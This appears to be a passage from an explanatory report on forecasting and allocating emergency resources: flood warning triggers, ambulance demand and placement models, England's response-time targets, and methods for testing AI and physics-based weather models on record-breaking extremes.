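Cash given to a poor family before a flood that never comes still buys food, so a false alarm can do some good. If each $1 million paid in a false alarm did $0.5 million of good, the break-even probability would fall from 33% to 20%, and the 25% trigger would become the best choice. Evacuating people for a flood that never comes brings them no such benefit, so an evacuation trigger should usually be higher than a cash trigger that prevents the same harm.

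The best trigger also depends on the size of the fund. A 25% trigger requires $70 million over the decade. A $30 million fund using it would run out partway through, perhaps just before the worst flood, so it would do better with the 50% trigger even if each payout at 25% were worthwhile.

The formula also assumes that the probabilities stay accurate. If the climate shifts so that floods follow half of the 25% forecasts, each payout at that level would prevent $1.5 million of harm on average for $1 million. But with the trigger still at 50%, the fund would not pay. Over the 40 district-seasons, by following its rules, the fund would miss 20 floods and lose $20 million of net benefit.

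### Texas, July 2025

In the early hours of 4 July 2025, flash floods in central Texas killed more than 130 people, most of them along the Guadalupe River in Kerr County. Twenty-seven of the dead were campers and counsellors at Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp on the river.

The National Weather Service had issued a flood watch the previous afternoon. It expected isolated rain totals of five to seven inches, but more than ten fell in places. At 1:14 a.m. it issued a flash-flood warning for part of the county, which sent an alert to mobile phones, and at 4:03 a.m. it declared a flash-flood emergency, its highest level. The forecast understated the rain, but the 1:14 warning would count as a hit in any recall calculation.

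Local officials testified in Kerrville on 31 July before the committees that the Texas legislature set up to review the disaster. The first warning had reached Kerr County, but the officials with the authority to act on it were asleep. William Thomas, the county's emergency management coordinator, said that he had been ill and that his wife woke him at about 5:30 a.m., more than four hours after the warning. The county judge, Rob Kelly, the county's chief elected official, was at a lake house in another county.

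Others were awake but lacked the authority to send an alert. In recorded radio traffic from 4:22 a.m., a firefighter asked the dispatcher to message residents through the county's phone-alert system, and the dispatcher replied that a supervisor would have to approve it. The county could have removed that step by setting a trigger in advance, such as telling dispatchers to send the message and telephone every riverside camp whenever the Weather Service issued a night-time flash-flood warning for the upper river.

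The county also had no sirens along the river. It sought about $1 million in federal mitigation money for a warning system in the late 2010s but did not get it. In Comfort, a town downstream, the volunteer fire department sounded its sirens and reported no deaths. Comfort also had hours more notice, so the sirens alone don't explain the outcome. In September 2025, Texas passed laws requiring sirens in flood-prone areas and keeping camp cabins out of floodplains.

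An automatic rule would have caused false alarms. If Google's estimate of 44% precision held for Kerr County, more than half of the warnings would have woken a camp when no flood came. But suppose that moving the children uphill for a night costs $5,000 in staff time and disruption, and that it would prevent 0.1 expected deaths in a real flood. At $14.2 million a life, the move is worth $1.42 million if a flood comes, so by the trigger formula the camp should move the children whenever the chance of a flood is above about 0.35%.

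## Ambulances: forecasting calls and placing vehicles

A big city's ambulance service answers hundreds of calls a day, so its planners have far more data than fire or flood agencies do and can usually predict demand well on an ordinary day. But a fleet that copes on ordinary days can quickly run out of vehicles in a heatwave, which raises demand across the whole city at once.

### Forecasting the number of calls

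Calls vary by weekday and season, and planners often start with a regression that scales an average up or down for each condition. *Short-term effect of temperature on cause-specific, sex-specific, and age-specific ambulance dispatches* fits one in each of the 77 districts of the Czech Republic. In simplified form, it is

log(expected dispatches) = average + weekday + holiday + season + humidity + temperature

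Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers. Suppose a city averages 400 calls a day, with 5% more on Mondays, 3% fewer in July and 12% more on hot days. The forecast for a hot Monday in July is 400 × 1.05 × 0.97 × 1.12, or about 456. The Czech model also spreads the effect of temperature over several days, because some people fall ill after the hottest day has passed.

Chance limits how accurate any forecast can be. If calls arrive independently, a day's total typically varies by the square root of its average, which is about 21 calls when the average is 456. The 49 calls that heat adds in this example are more than twice that. In a district that averages 20 calls a day, the total varies by four or five, while heat would add only two or three. A service can therefore forecast the effect of heat much better for a whole city than for one district.

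Other methods, of which ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) is one of the best known, forecast from recent calls. If Monday brought 40 more calls than expected, an ARIMA model might add 20 to Tuesday's forecast. It can respond to a flu outbreak without any data on flu, but it reacts to a heatwave a day late. A model that uses the weather forecast can raise its estimate in advance.

A 2026 review, *Modeling IN out-of-hospital emergency medical services*, lists ARIMA and regression with seasonal cycles among the state-of-the-art methods and also covers newer work with machine learning. Manaa and colleagues tried four machine learning techniques, forecasting ambulance coverage as a stand-in for demand, while Granberg and colleagues simulated where vehicles would be 30 to 60 minutes ahead. Scores from studies like these are little help in choosing the best method, because each study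 forecast a different quantity. *Forecasting the daily demand for emergency medical ambulances in England and Wales* (Monks, Harper and colleagues, 2023) selects a benchmark method for daily totals and validates it on separate data, so that new methods can be compared with it.

The benchmark predicts the number of calls that lead to a dispatch. When a service has no ambulance to send, some calls never become dispatches, so dispatch records understate demand on the worst days. A model trained on these records would underestimate demand on the next such day.

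### How much heat adds

Control-centre staff in Berlin have mostly judged the effect of weather from experience. In *Supporting Emergency Medical Services Through Weather-Based Forecasting of Demand*, Kruppke-Hansen, Becker and Rust (2026) compared the fire brigade's dispatch records for 2012–2025 with archived weather forecasts and found 10–15% more emergency calls during strong heat than in normal conditions. Archived forecasts were a good choice because planners will have only a forecast when they decide how many crews to call in. The team built a dashboard that predicts call volume for the coming days and planned to test it in the control centre in summer 2026.

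Queensland's figures are similar. *Ambulance Attendance in the State of Queensland, Australia* reports that attendances rose 9.3% on heatwave days in 2010–2019. For people aged 65 and over, *The odds and costs of ambulance attendances associated with heatwave severity* reports that the odds of needing an ambulance rose 1.4% in low-intensity heatwaves, 4.1% in severe ones and 9.7% in extreme ones. Low-intensity heatwaves accounted for 62% of the extra cost, presumably because they are much more common. That cost was only about $237,000 a year across the state. Heat adds little to an annual budget, but the danger comes from the extra calls arriving within a few days.

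In *Forecasting tool of hospital demand during heat periods*, Di Domenico, Wohlfender and colleagues (2026) found that including temperature made forecasts of emergency-room visits in Bern more accurate in particularly hot periods. The estimated effect of temperature grew above a daily mean of 25 °C, but with large uncertainty.

What happens on a day hotter than any in the records depends on the formula. *Predicting Ambulance Transport for Heat-Related Illness in Working Populations Under Climate Change* describes a Japanese model, fitted on 2018–2024, in which the risk is constant up to a threshold and then grows exponentially:

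expected transports = N × e^(λ(T − threshold))

Here *T* is the day's highest wet-bulb globe temperature, which combines heat, humidity and sunshine; *N* is the risk below the threshold; and λ sets how fast the risk grows. If λ were 0.3, transports would be 4.5 times the baseline at five degrees above the threshold and 20 times at ten degrees. This formula could overshoot outside its training data, whereas the flood networks levelled off. Planners would have little evidence for choosing between such formulas, because the records contain few extreme days.

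### What extra calls do to a fleet

The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang worked out how often all the lines in a telephone exchange would be busy, and planners can use the same formula for ambulances. The load *a* is the number of calls an hour multiplied by the hours each call takes. With *c* ambulances, the probability that all of them are busy is

B = (aᶜ / c!) ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ/c!)

where c! means c × (c − 1) × … × 1. With ten ambulances and six calls an hour of one hour each, *a* is 6. The top of the fraction is 16.7 and the bottom is 386.2, so all ten are busy 4.3% of the time. The table shows what happens as calls increase:

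| Calls an hour | Change | All ten busy | Ambulances needed to get back to 4.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | – | 4.3% | 10 |
| 6.6 | +10% | 6.3% | 11 |
| 6.9 | +15% | 7.5% | 12 |
| 9.0 | +50% | 16.8% | 14 |
| 12.0 | +100% | 30.2% | 17 |

An increase in calls as large as the one found in Berlin makes failures about 1.5 times as common, or a little more, and a 50% increase makes them nearly four times as common. The fleet does not have to grow as fast as the number of calls, because a larger fleet absorbs random peaks in demand better.

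Longer jobs have the same effect as more calls. Six calls an hour that take 90 minutes each also give a load of 9 and a failure rate of 16.8%. Jobs often run long because crews have to wait to hand patients over to hospital staff. *Climate Change Emergency System Strain and Code Black Events* (2026), a study of Thunder Bay, Ontario, attributes most periods with no free ambulance to these delays. A heatwave can bring more calls and longer jobs at the same time. Ten per cent more calls, with each job 15 minutes longer, would leave all ten ambulances busy 13.3% of the time, three times the usual rate.

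The formula assumes that calls go elsewhere, for example to a neighbouring service, when no ambulance is free. If callers wait instead, the average wait over all calls is 1.5 minutes at six calls an hour and 40 minutes at nine, if demand stays at that level long enough for the queue to build. At twelve calls an hour, the ten ambulances cannot keep up, and the queue grows by two calls every hour until demand falls.

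A forecast of average demand can lead a planner to underestimate how often every ambulance is busy. Suppose half the days bring three calls an hour and half bring nine. The average is six, but all ten ambulances are busy 8.4% of the time, about twice the rate calculated from the average. The planner needs to know the range of likely demand as well as the average.

### British Columbia, June 2021

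In late June 2021, temperatures passed 40 °C in much of British Columbia during the event known as the heat dome. The province's coroners later attributed 619 deaths between 25 June and 1 July to heat. Calls to 911 doubled at the peak, according to the Government of British Columbia's (2022) summary of the coroners' review.

Global News' *Review into B.C.'s 2021 heat-related deaths calls for more coordinated response* (2022) reports that calls reached 11,970 on 28 June. The call centre aimed to answer 95% of calls within five seconds, but 29% took longer between 26 and 30 June, and 52% took longer on 29 June. The Prince George Citizen (2022) described the situation as "a near collapse of emergency ambulance services".

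Paramedics attended 332 of the people who died, with a median response time of 10 minutes and 25 seconds. In 50 cases they took 30 minutes or more. Seventeen callers were on hold for an extended period, and six were told that no ambulance was available. These delays barely show in the median, because it does not change when the longest waits get longer.

The doubling is far larger than the 10–15% increase in Berlin's records. Part of the gap arises because 911 also takes police and fire calls, and part because the doubling was a single peak, while Berlin's figure is an average over many hot days. Even so, a service that had planned for 15% more calls would have been badly short of vehicles and call-takers. The heat dome was the hardest kind of input shift because the province had no comparable days on record.

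It is less clear how many people more ambulances would have saved. Paramedics did not attend 287 of the 619 people who died (46%). The review found that 98% of the 619 died indoors, 56% lived alone, and only 7% had air conditioning at home. Some of those whom paramedics did not attend probably never called, or collapsed before they could. Response-time statistics omit these people because they measure time from the call. An allocation rule that minimised response time would not have sent anyone to check on them. The review recommended identifying and supporting the people most at risk before a heatwave.

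### Covering the most calls

Ambulances wait between calls at stations or street corners, and a placement model proposes where. The simplest models maximise coverage. The planner sets a time limit, say nine minutes, and counts a district as covered if a vehicle can reach it within that time. The model then chooses a fixed number of stations so that the covered districts contain as many calls as possible.

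This version assumes that every station always has a vehicle ready. Erkut, Ingolfsson and Erdoğan (2007), in *Ambulance Location for Maximum Survival*, note that ambulances are busy 30–70% of the time. Expected-coverage models account for this. If each vehicle is busy a fraction *p* of the time, independently of the others, and *k* vehicles are in range, the chance that at least one is free is 1 − pᵏ.

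Suppose a service has two ambulances. A city makes ten urgent calls a day and a distant village makes three. One ambulance goes to the city, and the second goes wherever it covers more additional calls:

| Share of time busy | Calls added in the city | Calls added in the village | Second ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 | Village |
| 50% | 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | City |

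When vehicles are busy more than 30% of the time, the model moves the village's only ambulance to the city. In a heatwave, this would happen just when the village's older residents were most at risk. The move maximises coverage, but a service might want minimum coverage for every district, and it would have to write that into the model.

Placement also matters less as the fleet gets busier. Erkut and colleagues point out that when only one vehicle is free, it will respond from wherever it is. At the peak of a heatwave, more crews and quicker hospital handovers will probably help more than better placement. On quieter days, travel distances are worth optimising, and the square-root law from the New York fire project gives a first estimate of them.

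### Placing vehicles by expected survival

A nine-minute limit treats an arrival after one minute and an arrival after nine as equally good. It also treats ten minutes as a complete failure. For cardiac arrest, which doctors have studied most, survival falls smoothly with time. De Maio and colleagues estimated this curve from records in Ontario, where *t* is the response time in minutes:

survival = 1 / (1 + e^(0.679 + 0.262t))

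It gives 34% at zero minutes, 12% at five, 4.6% at nine and 3.6% at ten. The curve is nearly flat around the nine-minute limit, so going from nine minutes to ten lowers the figure by about one percentage point.

Erkut and colleagues show how poorly a coverage model can place a station, using an example of two places 18 minutes apart. Place A has ten cardiac arrests and place B has one. A station halfway between them reaches both in nine minutes, so a coverage model chooses it. On the Ontario curve, 0.5 of the eleven patients would survive on average. With the station at A, coverage falls to ten calls out of eleven, but about 3.4 patients survive. The survival estimate for A is optimistic because it assumes an instant response, and moving the station there lowers the chance of survival at B from 4.6% to 0.5%.

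Services have mostly accepted some inequality of this kind. In North America the common standard was to reach 90% of calls within 9 minutes in towns, 15 in rural areas and 30 in wilderness, according to the same paper. Defenders of equal access can object that rural lives count for less under such a rule. The reply is that equal response times would mean spending far more to save a rural life than an urban one, which also values lives unequally.

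Erkut and colleagues then tested the idea on data from Edmonton, Canada, with 180 demand points and 16 possible stations. They placed stations by coverage, by average distance and by expected survival, and scored every plan by its expected number of survivors. The coverage plans had up to 7.7% fewer expected survivors than the survival plans, and the average-distance plans up to 23.5% fewer. When stations were placed by coverage, adding a ninth reduced expected survivors, because the model spread the stations out to reach districts just inside the limit. Once 13 stations covered the whole city, adding more could not improve coverage.

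Halving every survival probability did not change the best station locations. This is reassuring because nobody knows the survival curve precisely for a given city, and the best locations depend more on the curve's shape than on its height.

Much of the gain from switching to a survival model disappears when the coverage model is more realistic. Travel times vary, so a district seven minutes away is not certain to get an ambulance within nine. When the coverage model uses the probability of arriving in time, coverage declines gradually with distance, much as survival does. The average gain then fell to 0.9%. When both models also allowed for busy vehicles, they tied in 51 of 126 tests, the survival model did better in 43, and the coverage model did better in 32. A service that already uses a detailed coverage model therefore has little to gain from changing its objective, while one that uses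 a simple nine-minute map could gain a lot. The numbers of survivors are calculated, and the paper did not measure deaths before and after a change.

The survival model also uses cardiac arrest to represent all urgent calls. The Queensland study found that heatwaves bring many more calls for dehydration, heat exposure and sepsis, and the survival curves were not estimated for any of these conditions. A plan that saves the most cardiac arrest patients in an ordinary week may not be the best plan for patients in a heatwave.

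#### When a faster ambulance isn't what helps

Response time also leaves out what happens before the ambulance arrives. Valenzuela and colleagues fitted a survival curve for patients in Tucson and King County, Washington, whose heart rhythm a defibrillator can correct. It uses the minutes from collapse to chest compressions (CPR) and to defibrillation:

survival = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.260 + 0.106 × CPR + 0.139 × defibrillation))

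If the ambulance arrives after eight minutes, and the crew starts CPR at once and defibrillates a minute later, the patient has a 14% chance of surviving. If a bystander starts CPR after one minute and the ambulance still arrives after eight, the chance is 25%. Without the bystander, the ambulance would have to arrive in about five minutes to achieve the same chance. These figures are based on an association in records, so other differences between patients may explain part of the gap. Still, a city that judged itself on response time alone would not count the benefit of training its residents in CPR.

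Some researchers doubt that faster ambulances help much within the usual range of response times. Blackwell and Kaufman, whom Erkut and colleagues cite, found little evidence that tightening response standards would improve survival unless the new limit was five minutes or less. The Ontario curve is consistent with a small effect in the usual range. Cutting a response from nine minutes to eight adds 1.3 percentage points to the chance of survival, compared with 4.3 for a cut from three minutes to two.

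### England's eight-minute target

In 1996 England set its ambulance services a target of reaching 75% of Category A (immediately life-threatening) calls within eight minutes. For years some services managed only 40%. In 2002–03 the government made the target a main part of the published star ratings, and managers of services that failed could lose their jobs. By the end of that year the worst service had reached nearly 70%, according to *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006).

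Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, compared England, which had star ratings, with the rest of the United Kingdom, which had the same target but no star ratings. Only England met the target. They argue that measuring performance works when poor results damage a service's reputation.

The reputational threat also gave managers a reason to improve the figures without responding faster. Bevan and Hood describe an inspection that found "corrected" response times in a third of services. In an accurate record, the number of responses declines gradually from one minute to the next. In these records it jumped at eight minutes, which strongly suggested that staff had relabelled responses that took between eight and nine minutes. Services also differed in what they called life-threatening, so Category A made up less than 10% of emergency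 calls in some places and more than 50% in others. Some patients in urgent need waited behind less serious cases labelled Category A.

Relabelling alone can't explain the improvement. For a service to go from 40% to nearly 70% by relabelling, its ambulances would have had to reach almost a third of calls in the minute after the limit. Some of the gain was probably real, but the different definitions of Category A make it impossible to say how much, and Bevan and Hood found no systematic audit that could settle the question.

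Critics also alleged that some services moved depots from rural areas to towns. That may have been gaming, but a placement model would also move depots to towns if its objective were to reach 75% of calls within eight minutes, and might well do so if its objective were to maximise survival.

The target also tied up ambulances. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* reports that services sent several vehicles to the same call to be sure that one arrived in time, then stood down one in four before it got there. Hospitals had a separate target to deal with emergency patients within four hours, and some left patients in ambulances outside until they could meet it. In 2015–16, the ambulance service lost 606,000 hours to handover problems, not all of them due to the hospital target. That is equivalent to about 69 ambulances parked day and night for a year. There was no target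 for patients with less urgent conditions, and some waited several hours.

England replaced the eight-minute target in 2017. The new standard for the most urgent calls was an average response of seven minutes, with nine in ten reached within 15. The next category, which includes most suspected strokes and heart attacks, had an average of 18 minutes, and the least urgent calls had limits of two or three hours. Call handlers also got more time to find out what was wrong before sending a vehicle. An average has no cutoff, so recording a response of 8 minutes 10 seconds as 7 minutes 59 gains almost nothing, and long waits count in full.

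The Edmonton results suggest that average response time is a poor objective for placing vehicles, because every minute saved counts equally. Cutting one response from 20 minutes to 15 lowers the average as much as cutting another from seven minutes to two. On the Ontario curve, the first cut adds less than one percentage point to a cardiac patient's chance of survival, and the second adds about 16.

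## Testing a model on conditions it has not seen

An emergency service needs to know whether its model will still work on a day worse than any in its records. Most tests of this use past data and cost little. Running a model live for a season is slow and expensive, so a service should save that for models that have passed the other tests.

### Split the data by time

Developers test a model by hiding some of the data, training on the rest and scoring the predictions for the hidden part. The easiest way is to hide a random fifth of the rows. With weather hazards, this makes the model look more accurate than it is, because rows from the same storm resemble each other. If a storm cuts the power in 40 neighbouring counties, a random split puts about 32 of them in the training data and eight in the test. The model can estimate those eight from their neighbours, which it cannot do for a new storm.

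Essus, Vatsavai and Rachunok (2026), in *Data Leakage Inflates Generalizability of Power Outage Prediction Models*, measured the effect on models that could help utilities send out repair crews. They used 28 days of widespread power cuts on the US East Coast. The table gives the average error in customers per county, with ordinary weather data as the input and with the output of Prithvi, a large weather model from NASA and IBM:

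| Hidden data | Ordinary weather data | Prithvi |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of the rows | 1,807 | 1,720 |
| One whole state | 2,186 | 2,530 |
| One whole day of outages | 2,766 | 3,347 |

A utility that chose between the two models by their error on the random split would have picked Prithvi, which had the larger error on unseen storms. Neither model did meaningfully better on those storms than a baseline that predicted the same average for every county. That baseline was hard to beat because it used the held-out storm's own average, which no forecaster would know in advance.

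Holding out whole storms is still not enough, because a model tested on a 2019 storm may have trained on storms from 2022. An agency has no data from future years, which in a changing climate contain information about the change. *RainCheck* (2026), a study of rainfall forecasts in Bangladesh, compared a random split with one that trained on 1950–1999 and tested on 2005–2013. It scored models by AUC, the probability of ranking a random rainy day above a random dry one. Under the random split, a model given only the place and date scored 0.889, higher than every model under the time split, including those given the previous week's rain. The random split had let the model learn from other stations' rainfall on the day it was predicting.

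Splitting data at a cut-off date can also leak information if a fire burns through that date. *Evaluating the Generalizability of Foundation Models for Extreme Environmental Events* (2026), which tests forecasts of smoke from California wildfires, therefore keeps all the data for each combination of fire and monitoring site together. An agency should do the same with any fire or flood that spans its cut-off. It can also test a model more than once on its records by moving the cut-off forward a year at a time, as *XGBoost meets INLA* (2025) does for Portuguese wildfires.

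Testing a model on later data can reveal changes that a random split would hide. *Predicting Critical Outcomes in Suspected Cardiopulmonary Emergencies Using Dispatch Narratives* (2026) describes a model that uses call-takers' notes in Nanning, China, to estimate which patients are in a critical condition. The team trained it on data from 2021–2024 and tested it on data from 2025, when the share of critical patients fell from 35.3% to 24.2%. The model's ranking was still useful, and the 10% of calls with the highest scores included 32% of the critical patients.

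The predicted probabilities were much too high, however. The model's Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (lower is better), was 0.188. Giving every patient the true 2025 rate would have scored 0.183, but a service could not have known that rate. Giving everyone the old rate would have scored about 0.196, so the model did add something. Sending an advanced crew to the 10% of calls with the highest predicted risk would have worked, but sending one whenever the predicted risk passed 50% would have used too many crews. The falling rate only partly explains the overestimates, because the team had also given critical cases extra weight in training.

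### Hold out the worst events

Later years can be an easy test if they are mild, so an agency should also keep its largest events out of the training data. In *A Flood Prediction Benchmark Focused on Unknown Extreme Events*, Bratzel, Wittek and Rausch trained neural networks on earlier data from Goslar, a German town that flooded in 2017, and tested them on a period that included the flood. The water at the gauge reached 170 cm, although it is below 10 cm about three-quarters of the time.

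Their better network had a Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency of 0.97 for forecasts two hours ahead and 0.95 for four hours. They then scored only the 15-minute readings that matter for a warning, the 297 taken when the water was above 40 cm and rising. Forecasts were more than 10 cm too low for 26 of these at two hours and for 60, or 20%, at four hours, so dangerous errors more than doubled while the overall score barely fell. A simpler network was more than 10 cm too low for 135 at four hours.

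Bratzel and colleagues also measured the longest run of low forecasts. For the better network, it was nine forecasts, or two and a quarter hours. Nine separate misses would each delay a warning by 15 minutes, but nine in a row could prevent any warning before the flood arrived. After the test, the developers should return the flood to the training data and retrain, because the final model needs every available example.

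### The record-breaking test of AI weather models

Fire, flood and ambulance models all depend on weather forecasts, which AI models increasingly supply. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested whether such models can forecast weather beyond the range of their training data. The study appeared in *Science Advances* in April, and other researchers can copy its procedure:

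1. Take ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather, for 1979–2017, the training period of most of the AI models.
2. For every land grid square outside Antarctica (about 28 km wide at the equator) and each calendar month, find the highest temperature, the lowest temperature and the strongest wind.
3. Count every later reading that passes its record, and score the forecasts for those readings.

The team ran its tests on data from 2018 and 2020. The 2020 data alone contained 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These came from far fewer separate events, because one heatwave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring grid squares. The records are also monthly, so a mild January day can count as a heat record.

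The AI models were GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei and FuXi from a team in Shanghai, along with operational versions of the first two. The researchers compared them with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three models predicted wind better.

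For record-breaking weather, the ranking reversed, and HRES had smaller errors than the AI models for heat, cold and wind at nearly every lead time. Its advantage was largest in the first few days. The AI models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. They behaved as if their forecasts for each place had a soft cap, much like the flood networks, whose predictions levelled off. The pattern was the same in 2018. Zhang and colleagues also cite research in which AI models did worse than HRES on the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, which overwhelmed British Columbia's ambulances.

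#### Does scoring only the records favour one side?

Suppose the same weather pattern occurs on 100 days, and the old record is 42 °C. The temperature reaches 44 °C on ten of the days and 38 °C on the other 90. One model forecasts the average, 38.6 °C, every day, and another always forecasts 44 °C. On the ten record days, the second model is right and the first is 5.4 °C too low. But the second model raises 90 false alarms, which a test on record days alone would not count.

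Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. It matters because the AI models in the study were trained to minimise squared error or something similar, which pushes their forecasts towards the average of possible outcomes, while HRES simulates one possible future. Zhang and colleagues knew about the problem and ran other checks, including precision and recall, which also favoured HRES.

Zhang then joined critics of the original comparison in a follow-up. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, tested forecasts for 2022, one to ten days ahead, and counted both misses and false alarms:

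| Model | Recall, heat records | Precision, heat records | Recall, wind records | Precision, wind records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 53% | 35% | 38% | 38% |
| GraphCast | 30% | 50% | 9% | 32% |
| Aurora (AI) | 27% | 71% | 10% | 64% |
| Pangu-Weather | 18% | 50% | 4% | 24% |

HRES predicted the most records, but most of the heat records it forecast did not occur. Most of the models' forecasts were similarly informative about records, and the models differed mainly in how often they forecast one. An ambulance service that can call in extra crews cheaply would prefer HRES for its high recall, while one that has to cancel staff leave for every alarm might prefer Aurora for heat.

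#### Newer models

GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi each give a single forecast. Newer AI systems produce an ensemble, a set of several dozen forecasts whose spread gives the probability of an event. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two of these systems with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on the heat records of 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the ECMWF ensemble, compared with 9–17% for Google's WeatherNext 2. A routine statistical correction reduced the ECMWF figure to 9–16%, but WeatherNext 2 still gave better probabilities.

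The team also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations, where 50–52% of the records were above every AI forecast and 62–63% were above every ECMWF forecast. The AI models still did better, but a service that planned for the hottest AI forecast would have underestimated about half of the station records.

In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested four AI ensembles on weather from 2022. In forecasts made two days ahead, all four beat ECMWF's ensemble on heat records, by 18–34% on a score that combines the chance and size of a record. Three also beat it on wind records, by 16–19%, but the fourth, a small version of Google's GenCast, did 29% worse than ECMWF's. Nearly all of the heat advantage of WeatherNext 2, one of the four, came from days without a record, when its false alarms were smaller. On record days it did slightly worse than ECMWF's ensemble.

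Both studies also found that model rankings can change depending on which dataset is treated as the truth. Still, they refute the general claim that AI models fail on conditions beyond the historical record. A heat service should now consider an AI ensemble, while a fire service, which relies on wind forecasts, should test the particular model it plans to use.

#### Rainfall

Zhang and colleagues left out rainfall because ERA5's rainfall data have large regional biases. In *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026), Kyle Hilburn of Colorado State University says that extreme rain is hard to model and to observe. Flood services therefore cannot rely on the record-breaking test or the newer results for heat.

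The limited evidence is mixed. *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2025) found that AI models did much better on temperature extremes than on rainfall extremes. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), which included rainfall, GraphCast often scored best at short lead times. But that score came after a statistical correction fitted to the test data, so it reflects the best the model could achieve. *ExtremePhysBench* (2026) has since assembled 820 extreme events from 2022–2025, including 275 rainfall events, for developers to test. A flood service should also repeat the three steps above with its own rain gauges.

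### Simulate events beyond the record

Past records cannot include the worst event still to come, so the next test uses simulated events. Like the design storms in the Swiss flood study, these can only show whether the model's response is plausible. The developers raise the rain, wind or number of calls in steps and check that the prediction rises by a plausible amount each time. Essus and colleagues cite an earlier outage model that gave unrealistic results for winds stronger than those in its training data. If calls double in the ten-ambulance example, a sound staffing model should predict a need for about 17 ambulances.

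Scaling up an old storm may produce weather that could never happen. Zhang and colleagues point out that climate models can generate extremes that obey the laws of physics. AI models can generate extremes too, but they need to be tested themselves. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) presents StormGen, which learns from a short rainfall record. Its developers withheld real storms and had StormGen generate 32 versions of each from its initial rainfall, without telling it how long or intense the storm became. This test was needed because another AI model, trained without the strongest tropical cyclones, could not forecast Category 5 storms.

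Developers can also train on simulated extremes. They should then test on events from a different simulator, because a model that has learned the first simulator's mistakes could still do well on that simulator's events.

### Score the allocation as well as the forecast

A forecast with a larger error can lead to a better decision. Suppose a crew would save 300 acres at fire A and 400 at fire B. One model predicts savings of 360 and 350, and another predicts 100 and 200. The first is off by an average of 55 acres, but following it would send the crew to A, where it would save 100 fewer acres than at B. The second is off by an average of 200 acres but correctly favors B. An agency should therefore score models on where crews would go and what that would achieve.

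Replaying a past season with a new model works for testing forecasts, because a river rose to the same height whatever the model would have predicted. For allocations, though, the records contain only the outcomes of the choices dispatchers made. Suppose they assigned a crew 100 times and the new rule agrees with 70 of those choices. Those 70 cases cannot show whether the rule is better than the dispatchers, because both made the same choice. In the other 30, nobody knows how the fire would have grown if the crew had gone elsewhere.

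This replay problem is more serious for some services than for others. Emergency calls mostly come in regardless of where ambulances are parked, so a planner can replay a day's calls with the vehicles in new positions and calculate the travel times. The replay has to run through the whole day in order, because sending a different ambulance to one call changes which ones are free for the next. It still cannot show who would have survived. Replay fails almost completely for wildfires, because crews change the fire.

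Simulation can fill in the missing outcomes if the simulator is independent of the model that proposes the allocation. The wildfire optimiser's savings were not tested this way, because they were calculated inside its own learned model. The most uncertain number in a fire simulator is how much a crew slows a fire, so the agency should run the simulator with that effect halved and doubled. If the new rule beats current practice in every case, its advantage doesn't depend on guessing that effect correctly.

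Expert reviewers can consider things that simulators leave out, such as a closed road or an exhausted crew. They should see only the information available on the morning of the decision, and should not know which plan came from the software. They are good at spotting plans that would not work, but they can't judge whether a plan would save 300 acres or 400, and they may prefer plans that resemble their own usual choices.

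An agency can also collect the missing evidence itself. When dispatchers judge two options equally good, they could choose by coin toss and record the choice and its outcome. After 200 such cases, the new rule will agree with the coin in about 100. The average outcome of those 100 is a fair estimate of what the rule would have achieved in all 200, and the other 100 show what the opposite choices achieved. This method needs no simulator, but it tests the rule only on close calls.

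### Shadow running through a severe season

Shadow running means running the system on live data and recording its advice without acting on it. This exposes problems that tests on past data can miss. For example, Zhang and colleagues note that ERA5 includes observations made up to nine hours after the start of a forecast. No live system has those observations when the forecast starts. Live data can also arrive late or not at all, and a proposal that takes three hours to produce may be useless.

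The agency should log each proposal before the outcome is known, along with what the dispatchers did. Dispatchers should not see the advice, because it might change their decisions and spoil the comparison. Developers should not alter the model during the season, because the results from before and after the change would come from different systems. Shadow running produces an up-to-date list of disagreements between the model and the dispatchers for the simulator and the reviewers, but it does not solve the replay problem, since nobody follows the advice.

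The trial has to include a severe season, because a quiet one rarely requires hard choices. If one season in five is severe, three seasons of shadow running have a 49% chance of including one. The Northwest went at least seven years without a day at Preparedness Level 5. Running the system in several regions at once would shorten the wait, though a bad year often affects many regions.

If the new system is better, delaying its use means worse allocations in the meantime. One compromise is to use it on ordinary days and keep the existing method for severe ones until the trial is complete. Forecasts can still be compared after the trial. KIT's *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026) reports that Zhang and colleagues recommend using AI and physics-based forecasts in parallel, so every new extreme would test both.

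### An acceptance checklist

The agency should write down its limits before it sees any results, because it is easy to excuse a failure afterwards. Any one of these results should stop deployment, even if the average score is excellent:

| Test | Stop deployment if |
|---|---|
| Later years, with whole events kept together | The model does no better than a simple baseline or the current method |
| Worst events held out | Forecasts stay too low for longer than the service's warning time |
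| Record-breaking weather | Errors grow with the margin of the record and there is no second forecast to check against |
| Simulated extremes | Predictions level off or fall as the hazard gets worse |
| Allocation in an independent simulator | The rule does worse than current practice on severe days, or wins only under one assumption about crews |
| Expert review | Reviewers find a dangerous proposal that staff would not have time to catch |
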